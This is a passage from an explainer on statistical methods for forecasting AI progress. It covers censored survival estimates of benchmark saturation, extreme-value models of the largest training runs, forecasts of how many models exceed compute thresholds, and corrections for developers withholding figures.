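These data show only whether each benchmark was saturated at one point in time. A saturated benchmark of age a has a waiting time in (0, a], and an unsaturated one has a waiting time in (a, ∞), so Turnbull's estimator could in principle use all 60. The result would be hard to trust, both because saturation can reverse if a new kind of model pulls ahead and because Akhtar and colleagues kept only benchmarks with reasonably current results for several models, which excludes many that developers had abandoned.

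### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 launched on 11 July 2025 with 50 research-level problems and a best score of about 5%, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (Sina, 2026). Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The record rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro and then 19% with Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 31% for that model in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

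In early May 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 Tier 4 problems corrected and 7 removed, which left 43. Two are public, so scores are normally based on the other 41.

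| Problem set | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best at launch | About 5% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Corrected | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
| Corrected | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

By 12 September, when Sina published these scores, Claude Fable 5 had passed 90% on the corrected Tier 4 set, with 37 of 41 problems correct. If the corrected set counts, the waiting time is therefore more than 11 months and at most 14. With one fewer correct answer, the model would have scored 87.8%.

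Changing the problem set makes the crossing harder to interpret. Errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems. If all 19 had caused the grader to reject correct answers, no model could have scored much above 62% on the original set, so scores would never have reached 90%. The gap between 38% and 83% therefore reflects both better models and better questions. To separate the two effects, a forecaster would need one model's scores on both sets. Traders who considered only the pace of progress could have missed the effect of the new questions, even though the market's rules allowed for an updated problem set of comparable difficulty.

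The test conditions had also changed before that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the limit on how many tokens a model could use rose tenfold in November 2025, and that several models were regraded on two faulty problems in January 2026. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on those and 55% on the other 20, which is some evidence against cheating for that model but not for later ones.

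Sina reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The tier still separates models, however. The index of Akhtar and colleagues, calculated from the three scores on the corrected set, is only 0.44 because 97.6% is well ahead of 83.0%. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether "saturation" means that every problem has been solved by at least one AI or that the scores no longer separate models.

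### Retirement as a competing event

A benchmark can also leave the waiting group because people stop using it. For example, OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, in February 2026. As Akhtar and colleagues summarize OpenAI's reasons, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the code in training.

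Retirement of a benchmark is a competing event, because developers may never report a 90% score after it. Forecasters also need to define when a benchmark counts as retired, since one developer may stop publishing scores while others continue.

Suppose that two of the eight invented benchmarks, the ones marked 20+ and 30+, left because their organizers retired them. The Kaplan–Meier estimate treats them as if they were still waiting out of sight and would eventually have crossed like the others. It therefore gives a 77% chance of reaching 90% within 36 months. To find how many benchmarks really do so, the forecaster needs the cumulative incidence. At each crossing date, this adds

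(probability of having neither crossed nor retired so far) × (crossings / number still waiting)

| Month | Neither crossed nor retired, just before | Crossings / still waiting | Added to the chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 14 | 0.875 | 2/7 | 0.250 |
| 22 | 0.500 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| 36 | 0.250 | 1/2 | 0.125 |

The total is 62.5%. Another 25% of benchmarks retire by month 36, and 12.5% are still in use below 90%.

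The right figure for a question that resolves on a published score is 62.5%. Forecasting when AI systems will be able to do 90% of such tasks, whether or not anybody still runs the test, requires something closer to the Kaplan–Meier figure. That figure is only correct if a benchmark's retirement is unrelated to how soon its scores would have crossed the threshold.

### When censoring isn't independent

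Wang and colleagues assume in their survey that censoring happens at random. Researchers can sometimes arrange this. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, timed a program on more than 265,000 logic problems and couldn't wait for the slowest runs to finish. They gave each run a limit of 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time that averaged 12 hours. Because a run's limit didn't depend on how hard its problem was, the runs still going were a fair guide to how long the stopped ones would have taken.

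Organizers don't retire benchmarks at random, and this can bias the Kaplan–Meier estimate of when a threshold is crossed. If they drop a benchmark because models are about to master it, it would have crossed sooner than those that remain, so the estimate is too late. The estimate is too early if they drop a benchmark that might never have crossed because faulty tests hold scores down. SWE-bench Verified had both a fault that lowered scores, because its tests rejected working solutions, and one that raised them, because models were exposed to the benchmark in training.

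Benchmark revisions can also depend on AI progress. According to Sina, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models, and Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems before mathematicians checked them. Stronger models make such errors easier to find, so a benchmark is more likely to be revised as scores approach the threshold.

The forecaster can't tell the direction of the bias from the data, because nobody observes the crossings that retirement prevented, but can still calculate the extremes. If both retired benchmarks in the invented example would have reached 90% immediately after retirement, 7 of the 8 benchmarks (87.5%) would have crossed by month 36. If neither would ever have done so, the figure is 62.5%. The median changes only from 20 months in the first case to 22 in the second, so the conclusion about the median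 is much safer than the one about the slowest benchmarks.

### When progress speeds up

The early part of a survival curve draws on both old and new benchmarks, but the part beyond 40 months, for example, draws only on benchmarks more than 40 months old, whose first years of results came from weaker models. If progress has sped up since, the later part of the curve overstates how long models will take to reach the threshold on a benchmark published today.

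Under the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the expected score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39/α index points, where α is the benchmark's slope. The top index value is rising 14 points a year, so this takes about 18 months for ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and 47 months for WeirdML (slope 0.08). At half the rate of progress, both times would double. A forecaster who knows a benchmark's slope and difficulty can estimate its crossing date from the capability trend and check the estimate against the lifetimes of past benchmarks.

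Without such estimates, forecasters can calculate the hazard separately for each calendar year. Suppose there were 2 crossings in 100 benchmark-months of waiting in 2024 and 6 in 100 in 2026. The pooled hazard is 4% a month, which implies a median wait of 17 months, but the 2026 hazard implies 12 months. The 2026 figure is more relevant but less certain, because it is based on only six crossings. Its 90% interval runs from 2.6% to 11.8% a month, which corresponds to a median wait of between 6 and 27 months.

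Even a good estimate of recent benchmark lifetimes may not carry over to a new kind of test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, giving each model a budget of $300 per problem. A computer checks each proof or disproof, and the set of problems is fixed, which removes much of the ambiguity that affected Tier 4. The best score was 3%, by GPT-6 Astra, so the time to 90% is still right-censored. Tier 4's waiting time of 11 to 14 months is a poor guide because mathematicians already knew the answers to those problems. Some of the 68 conjectures might stay out of reach at that budget indefinitely, so a forecast should leave some probability that the benchmark never reaches 90%.

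## Estimating the largest model and the top score with extreme-value methods

The first model to cross a threshold is usually the largest or best of its time, so many forecasting questions are about a maximum. An extra model can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the largest size depends on both how many models developers train and how large they typically are. If the logarithms of model sizes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the largest of 20 models averages 0.93 OOM above the mean, a factor of 8.6, and the largest of 100 averages 1.25 OOM above it. A trend line through all models would therefore badly underpredict the largest one. Withholding the size of one model out of 20 barely changes the average, but that model may be the largest.

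### The distribution of a maximum

Forecasters can divide their data into blocks, such as years, and keep only the largest value in each. For most well-known distributions, the block maximum approximately follows the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution when each block contains many independent values, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain. With a location μ and a scale s, the probability that the maximum is at most y is

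G(y) = exp{−[1 + γ(y − μ)/s]^(−1/γ)}

Here y is log₁₀ compute and γ is the shape parameter. If γ is positive, the upper tail is heavy, so very large maxima are fairly common. If γ is negative, no maximum can exceed μ − s/γ. If γ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(y − μ)/s)), the Gumbel distribution, which is also the limiting distribution of the maximum when log compute is normally distributed.

For AI models, the location parameter has to move with time, for example as μ = μ₀ + βt. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, consider what would happen if every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution. A record in the top 10% would take about ten more attempts to beat. The next record would be in about the top 5%, so it would take about 20. In the long run, the wait between records would grow by a factor of e each time. In their data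 on video-game speedruns and machine-learning benchmarks, the gaps instead stay constant or lengthen slowly, so either the distribution improves or the number of attempts grows exponentially.

The likelihood works as it did for censored regression, with G in place of the normal curve:

| What is known about the year's maximum | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exactly y | g(y), the slope of G at y |
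| At least L | 1 − G(L) |
| At most U | G(U) |
| Between L and U | G(U) − G(L) |

The Gumbel density is g(y) = ze^(−z)/s, where z = e^(−(y − μ)/s). The largest published figure is usually treated as a lower bound, because a larger model may be undisclosed. An upper bound can be calculated from chips.

### The shape parameter

Ten annual maxima say very little about γ. Under standard large-sample theory, the standard error of its estimate is about √(0.48/n) when γ is near zero, or 0.22 for ten maxima. A forecaster who estimates γ as 0 should therefore allow for anything from −0.36 to 0.36, and for more when the data also have to determine the trend. With a scale of 0.2 OOM, the maximum that has a 1% chance of being exceeded depends enormously on that choice:

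| γ | 99th percentile of the maximum, above μ | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.36 | 0.45 OOM | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0.92 OOM | 8.3 |
| 0.36 | 2.35 OOM | More than 200 |

Engelke and colleagues point out that a region without data contains no information, so any guarantee about it needs extra assumptions. For training compute, it is sensible to assume γ = 0 and then repeat the forecast with a few other values of γ.

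Another approach keeps every model above a threshold instead of one a year. If γ = 0, the distances above the threshold follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that a model exceeds the threshold by more than x is e^(−x/σ), where σ is the average distance. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP gives point estimates for 25 of them, which average 0.45 OOM above the threshold. The formula then predicts that 11% of the 25, or about three, exceed 10^26 FLOP. The list has two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. The expected value of the largest is

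0.45 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25) ≈ 1.72 OOM

above the threshold, or 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, against 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. The fit is surprisingly good for such rough estimates, but the models came out over more than two years, so part of the spread comes from growth.

### The effect of missing models

Suppose that developers train 20 models in a year, with a spread of 0.5 OOM as before, and publish figures for a random selection.

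| Models published | Expected maximum, above the mean | Shortfall | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 OOM | None | 1 |
| 10 | 0.77 OOM | 0.16 OOM | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 OOM | 0.35 OOM | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.28 OOM | 0.65 OOM | 4.5 |

When half the figures are public, the largest model has an even chance of being among them. If it isn't, the largest public figure falls short of the true maximum by an average of 0.33 OOM, a factor of 2.1. If the published share fell from all to half over four years, the public figures would understate growth in the maximum by an average of only 0.04 OOM a year. The error would be larger if developers deliberately withheld the largest values.

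The same calculation applies to Epoch AI's list. If the eight models without point estimates have the same distribution as the other 25, including them raises the expected maximum by 0.12 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.3.

### The compute record

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. None of the ten latest posts on Epoch AI's site in early December announced a larger one. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from July 2025, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026 and about 4.8 × 10^27 by early December.

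Grok 4 is an unreliable starting point for that projection. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. Performing 5 × 10^26 operations in that time would require 57% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range, or 29% in 8-bit. At 40% utilization in 16-bit, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26, and Grok 3 would hold the record for training compute. Because Grok 3 came out earlier, in February 2025, a projection from its estimated compute would have more time to grow and would reach 4.5 × 10^27 by July 2026, almost twice the projection from Grok 4.

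The flat record could mean that growth has slowed or that developers haven't disclosed larger runs. The GEV likelihood shows how much the estimate depends on whether Grok 4 is treated as the true maximum. The table below covers the 12 months from July 2025, including Grok 4's release. It sets γ = 0, assumes a scale of 0.2 OOM, and uses a rough upper limit based on data center capacity. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. That is 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, or about 10^27.4 FLOP in five months.

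| Growth since Grok 4 | Location, μ | Exactly 10^26.7 | At least 10^26.7 | Between 10^26.7 and 10^27.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 27.4 | 7 × 10^−13 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 times | 27.0 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| None | 26.7 | 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Under these assumptions, fivefold growth is practically impossible if Grok 4 was the largest run of the year. If Grok 4 only sets a lower bound on the largest run, the record is no reason to doubt fivefold growth. With the upper limit added, the evidence favours a doubling over fivefold growth by 2.3 to 1, which is weak, especially since a developer could exceed that limit by combining several sites.

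Random non-disclosure can't easily account for the missing growth. The known record is 0.7 orders of magnitude below the trend in July 2026, and hiding a random half of 20 models would lower the expected record by only 0.16. Even if only two of the 20 were public, the expected shortfall would be 0.65. Non-disclosure explains the gap well only if outsiders know almost nothing about the largest runs specifically. That is plausible, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold their figures and Epoch AI doesn't infer the compute of reasoning models from their scores. xAI may hold the known record partly because outsiders have better information about its cluster.

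Some direct evidence also points to larger runs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's total compute supply, that training the model took around 10^27 FLOP. The analysis found no reliable estimates for other recent models. If Greenblatt is right, the record for training compute roughly doubled in nine months, a rate of about 2.5 times a year.

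Data-centre capacity also points to slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. If training runs stay on one site and don't get longer, their compute can't keep growing faster than that. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, but would still require about a fivefold increase each year.

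The true record has probably passed Grok 4 but grown less than fivefold a year. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI, enough for 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization. For the largest run completed by early December 2026, an interval of 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP seems reasonable. Confidence in this interval is about 80%, because the Grok 4 estimate could be too high and a developer could use 8-bit arithmetic or a longer run.

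Epoch AI had earlier projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold each year. The first model it could identify above that level was Grok 3, in February 2025. Either the projected date was slightly too early or an undisclosed model had already passed that level.

### How many models exceed a threshold

A count of large models is less fragile than a maximum, because one missing model lowers it by only one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast such counts up to 2028 for regulators who need to know how many models a compute threshold will cover. Their method has four steps:

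1. Project the total compute for AI training and use, growing about 4.1 times a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Give the largest model a share of that training compute. In a test on 2020 to 2023, they drew the share at random from 5% to 50%.
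4. Divide the compute among models of different sizes. The fraction that goes to models of size m or smaller is (m/M)^k, where M is the size of the largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1.

With k = 1, models ten times larger get ten times as much compute in total, so every order of magnitude contains the same number of models. That number is 2.3 divided by the largest model's share of the compute. If that share is 15%, about 15 models a year fall within one order of magnitude of the largest. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for this group is 14 to 16 a year.

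The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows faster each year because the largest training run moves further above the threshold. Suppose the largest run is 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) above 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and gains 0.6 OOM a year. At 15 models per OOM, about 10, 20, 28 and 38 models are added in successive years, for a total of 96 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's full simulation has a median of 81.

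Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives an alternative projection based on investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models and how closely they cluster near the frontier.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 (90% interval) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 (90% interval) |
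| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 (scenarios) |

We can't yet test these forecasts properly because the public count on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP still dates from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning started from about 30 such models in April 2025. Epoch AI's list had 33, plus 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, the count would have to grow by 58% a year from 33, or by 37% a year from 55 if all 22 uncertain models are included.

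There is even less data on models above 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 have estimates above that threshold. GPT-4.5 is also above it if the hardware estimate is right, but not if the benchmark estimate is. Epoch AI projected ten such models by 2026. The known total is lower, but this doesn't refute the projection, because many recent models have no estimate.

In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable base models had a training compute estimate, and Epoch AI's projections deliberately cover only models that have one. Since 2010, the number of models with an estimate has grown 18% a year and the total number 12%, so extending both trends gives 155 models in 2030, 140 of them with an estimate. If secrecy lowers that share instead, the number of large models with an estimate will fall short of the forecast even if developers train as many as expected. Forecasters therefore need to say whether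 they are counting all large models or only those with a published estimate.

### The size of the next record

Benchmark records are also maxima, but a percentage can't exceed 100. A GEV distribution fitted directly to top scores would need a negative γ and an upper limit of exactly 100%, and a fit to a few records could easily put the limit elsewhere. Erdil and Sevilla avoid this by measuring each improvement in logits, which have no upper limit. Their model for benchmark c is

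log(improvement) = α_c + β_c log(t) + ε

where t is 1 for the first improvement on the original result, 2 for the second and so on. The logarithms are natural. On average α is −1.545 and β is −0.573, so the typical first improvement is 0.21 logits and the second is 0.14. Each benchmark has its own α, but the model estimates them together, so benchmarks with long histories inform forecasts for those with short ones.

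Suppose a benchmark's record stands at 90% after five improvements. The sixth improvement has a median size of 0.076 logits, which would take the record to 90.7%. The 95% interval for the new record is 90.1% to 95.0%. The interval is lopsided because a new record is always above the old one, and an improvement ten times the typical size is unlikely but possible.

Erdil and Sevilla first developed the method on speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, using 1,731 world records in 25 categories. Fitted to the first ten records in each category, the model predicted later improvements with an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for always predicting no improvement and 0.68% for the best moving average. A version that also simulated the dates of future records was more accurate than the no-improvement forecast when predicting eight weeks ahead.

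The machine-learning dataset contains 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. The model was fitted to the 254 benchmarks with enough history, leaving out the last improvement on each, and then used to predict the size of that improvement. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially with t did almost as well, at 10.8%, so the data can't establish which pattern is right.

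Predicting no improvement is a very weak baseline here because every held-out case was a record, so that forecast was certain to be wrong. The test shows that the model can estimate how large the next record will be if one occurs, but not when it will occur. To forecast the record by a given date, a forecaster would need to combine this model with a model of waiting times.

Erdil and Sevilla also suggested, based on the fitted β, that most machine-learning benchmarks were far from saturation. If β is below −1, improvements shrink so fast that the record approaches a limit short of perfection, but at about −0.5 they add up without limit. The estimate describes records up to 2021, when few may have been near the ceilings that faulty answer keys create. Erdil and Sevilla expected the pattern to change closer to such limits.

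### Sudden jumps and ARC-AGI-3

Erdil and Sevilla conclude that sudden large improvements are rare but possible, and that an improvement ten times the expected size occurs at most about once in fifty records. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a hard test of that view. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The April revision of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the best AI score at release as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July.

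In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports two scores for Astra from 3 September. Each used a different harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it keeps in view. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure.

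With only the like-for-like figure for Astra, and treating each gain as a single record, the jumps compare with Erdil and Sevilla's model as follows:

| Scores | Gain in points | Gain in logits | Multiple of the model's median | Chance of a gain this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50% to 30.16% | 29.7 | 4.45 | 21 | 0.5% |
| 30.16% to 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.36 | 9.5 | 3% |

Other AI models may have set records between March and July, which would divide the first gain into smaller steps. The statistical model's typical prediction would still be too low, since five improvements of median size add up to only 0.65 logits.

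One jump of this kind isn't surprising across a large collection of benchmarks. If each had a 0.5% chance, we would expect one or two among the 316 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected, and people pay most attention to the benchmarks that jump. But under the model, the chance of two such jumps in a row is only about 1 in 4,000, even allowing for some benchmarks having larger improvements than others. The model therefore probably understates the risk of jumps on new tests like this one. Its data end in 2021, and logits magnify changes near zero. For example, the difference between 0.37% and 0.50%, measured in logits, is larger than the model's typical first improvement. A forecaster should widen the model's intervals considerably for a new test with scores near zero.

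Switching harnesses would make the second jump look far larger. The rise from 30.16% to 99.9% is 7.75 logits, but 6.39 of those are the difference between two harnesses' scores for the same model on the same day. Each harness therefore needs its own series of records.

### Best-of-many reporting

Although missing models lead forecasters to underestimate the largest training run, selective reporting can inflate the top benchmark score. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score is partly due to luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers, and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

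Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented figure. The highest of the 27 ratings then averages 20 points above the true value. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the bias is

| Variants tested | Average bias of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |

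Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, real quality accounts for τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average. With τ and σ both at 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 variants leads the average by 28 points, 14 of which are luck. Retesting the winner on fresh votes removes the bias, because the new result doesn't depend on the error that helped it win.

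The top score on a benchmark can have this bias even if every developer reports a single honest run. If ten equally good models have errors of 2 points each, the best score averages 3 points too high. A forecaster who fits a trend to records should therefore treat the latest one as an overestimate until someone repeats the test, especially if the number of models near the top has been growing.

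## When withheld figures differ from published ones

Most of the methods described so far assume that withheld figures resemble published ones once the forecaster accounts for other known information, such as the release date. In censored regression, for example, a withheld value has no effect on the fitted line, which is correct only if the developer would have been equally likely to withhold it whatever its value. Otherwise, the likelihood of each published value must be multiplied by the probability that the developer would publish a value of that size. Each withheld value contributes the probability of withholding, averaged over the values it might have.

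### A slowdown that isn't there

Suppose training compute grows by 0.65 OOM a year, or 4.5 times, with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM among each year's models. In year 0, developers publish every figure. They then withhold the largest 25% in year 1, the largest 50% in year 2 and the largest 75% in year 3.

If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the smallest fraction p of the models averages σφ(z)/p below the true mean, where z is the point that cuts off that fraction. In year 3, p is 0.25, z is −0.674 and φ(z) is 0.318, so the published average is 0.5 × 0.318 / 0.25 = 0.64 OOM too low. This table gives the averages in OOM above the year-0 average:

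| Year | Withheld | True average | Published average | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.95 | 1.31 | 0.25 |

The published average grows by 0.44 OOM a year, a factor of 2.7. The four points lie almost exactly on a straight line, so nothing in the trend looks wrong. A forecaster who extended the line three more years would underestimate the true average in year 6 by a factor of 19.

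The published growth rate is too low because the withheld share keeps rising. If developers had withheld the largest 75% every year, the published average would always be 0.64 OOM too low but would grow at the right rate. If the share stopped rising after year 3, published growth would return to 4.5 times a year, and forecasters might mistake this for an acceleration.

### Why the published figures can't settle the question

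Suppose developers train 20 models in year 3. A forecaster has five published values, which average 1.31, and knows that 15 are missing. The missing models might have the same average, or they might be larger and bring the overall average to 1.95. Either explanation could produce the same five values and 15 gaps.

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves this in general. Any model in which withholding depends on the hidden value has a counterpart in which it doesn't. Both fit the observed data equally well, but they predict different missing values. In the example, the shrinking spread could be a sign that withholding depends on the hidden value, but it could also mean that the developers who still publish have become more alike.

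More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which don't. A larger sample with missing outcomes also has more of them missing. With 2,000 models a year instead of 20, the forecaster in the example would estimate the same wrong growth rate with a much smaller standard error.

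Some tests of whether figures are withheld at random can't show that they aren't. A forecaster might fill in the gaps by assuming that figures are missing at random, then check whether the filled-in values differ from the published ones. They won't differ, because the forecaster used that assumption to produce them. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) gives an example of this kind, in which any data can be made to fit the assumption.

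*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) checked whether researchers who propose AI methods report computing costs more often when their method outperforms the one it would replace. It found no such relationship in a sample of 1,122 (p = 0.81). But researchers could still omit high costs regardless of how well their methods performed. Similarly, a forecaster who found no link between models' benchmark scores and the disclosure of their sizes could not rule out that developers withhold large sizes.

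### The flat parameter series

According to Stanford HAI, published parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. This describes the top of the published range, since many notable models are far smaller. Withholding the largest models distorts the maximum even more than the average. In the invented example, with 20 models a year, the largest published model starts 0.93 OOM above the true average and ends 0.37 OOM below it. The size of the largest published model therefore grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year (0.21 OOM), while that of the largest model overall grows by a factor of 4.5. If the true growth factor were 2.7 a year, the same withholding would make the published maximum flat.

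The spread and the withheld shares in this example are invented, so it doesn't estimate how fast real parameter counts have grown, but it shows that a flat published series can hide substantial growth. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, developers made 45 available through an API, which lets customers use a model without seeing its parameters. The chapter also implies a parameter count well above 1 trillion. It describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as having nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, which would give Grok 4 about 2.9 trillion.

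Several large open-weight models from 2026, whose developers can't withhold the total, are close in size:

| Model | Total parameters |
|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | About 1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion |

These counts would keep a chart of published sizes near 1 trillion parameters regardless of what had happened to closed models. In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) writes that Chinese developers are moving to trillion-parameter models to narrow the gap with American rivals, and that DeepSeek's V4, from late April, was its first model above 1 trillion. By contrast, Chang writes that Anthropic's closed models Mythos and Fable "are estimated to have trillions of parameters", but doesn't attribute the estimate to anyone, so it deserves little weight.

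A developer that always discloses its figures gives a cleaner trend. DeepSeek's main open model had about 670 billion parameters in December 2024 and 1.6 trillion in April 2026, so its size grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Non-disclosure can't bias that rate, but DeepSeek may have been catching up with leading American developers, whose models could have grown more slowly.

Rising compute is only weak evidence that total parameter counts rose too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4. If the number of training tokens tripled, the number of active parameters would have grown about sevenfold. But a developer can activate a larger share of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters without increasing the total.

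### Modelling the decision to publish

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for selective reporting in 1979, using one equation for the value and another for the decision to publish it. In the notation of Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, the developer publishes when

r + u > 0

and the value is

y = f(x) + ε.

Here r is a score calculated from known facts about the model and its developer, f(x) is the expected value, and u and ε are everything the known facts leave out. The two unknown parts have a correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, developers tend to withhold values that are larger than expected. The average published value is then

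f(x) + ρσλ(r), with λ(r) = φ(r)/Φ(r)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The term λ(r) is known as the inverse Mills ratio, and it increases as publication becomes less likely.

In year 3 of the invented example, developers publish 25% of their figures, so r is −0.674 and λ(r) is 1.27. They withhold strictly by size, so ρ is −1. The shift is −1 × 0.5 × 1.27 = −0.64 OOM, the same size as before. If size were only part of the reason for withholding and ρ were −0.5, the shift would be half as large and the published figures would grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

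To use the correction, a forecaster has to estimate ρ without seeing the withheld values. This requires an instrument, a variable that affects whether a figure is published but not the figure itself. Suppose a new law makes half the developers publish everything in year 3, and these developers are otherwise like the rest. Their average would be 1.95, against a published average of 1.31 for the others, and the difference would show the effect of selection on the published figures. *Missing at Random or Not* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2020) also uses an instrument in its formal test of whether data are missing at random.

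Without an instrument, the same facts predict both the value and its publication. The forecaster can separate the two effects only through the assumed bell-curve shape of the errors. Howe measured how much this matters in simulations where the true values were known. The results below are for cases that were unlikely to be observed, with ρ at 0.9 and σ at 0.5:

| Method | True values inside 90% intervals | Average bias |
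|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Reweighting with exact publication probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman two-step, with instrument | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman two-step, without instrument | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman joint fit, without instrument | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Reweighting gives more weight to published cases that resemble the withheld ones. It fails here because the published cases are unusual in ways that the known facts don't capture, and the extra weight makes the problem worse. In the last row, the intervals contain the true value almost as often as they should, but only because they are very wide. This could easily mislead a forecaster, because the estimates are badly off and the fitted ρ is 0.14 instead of 0.9.

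### Evidence on benchmark reporting

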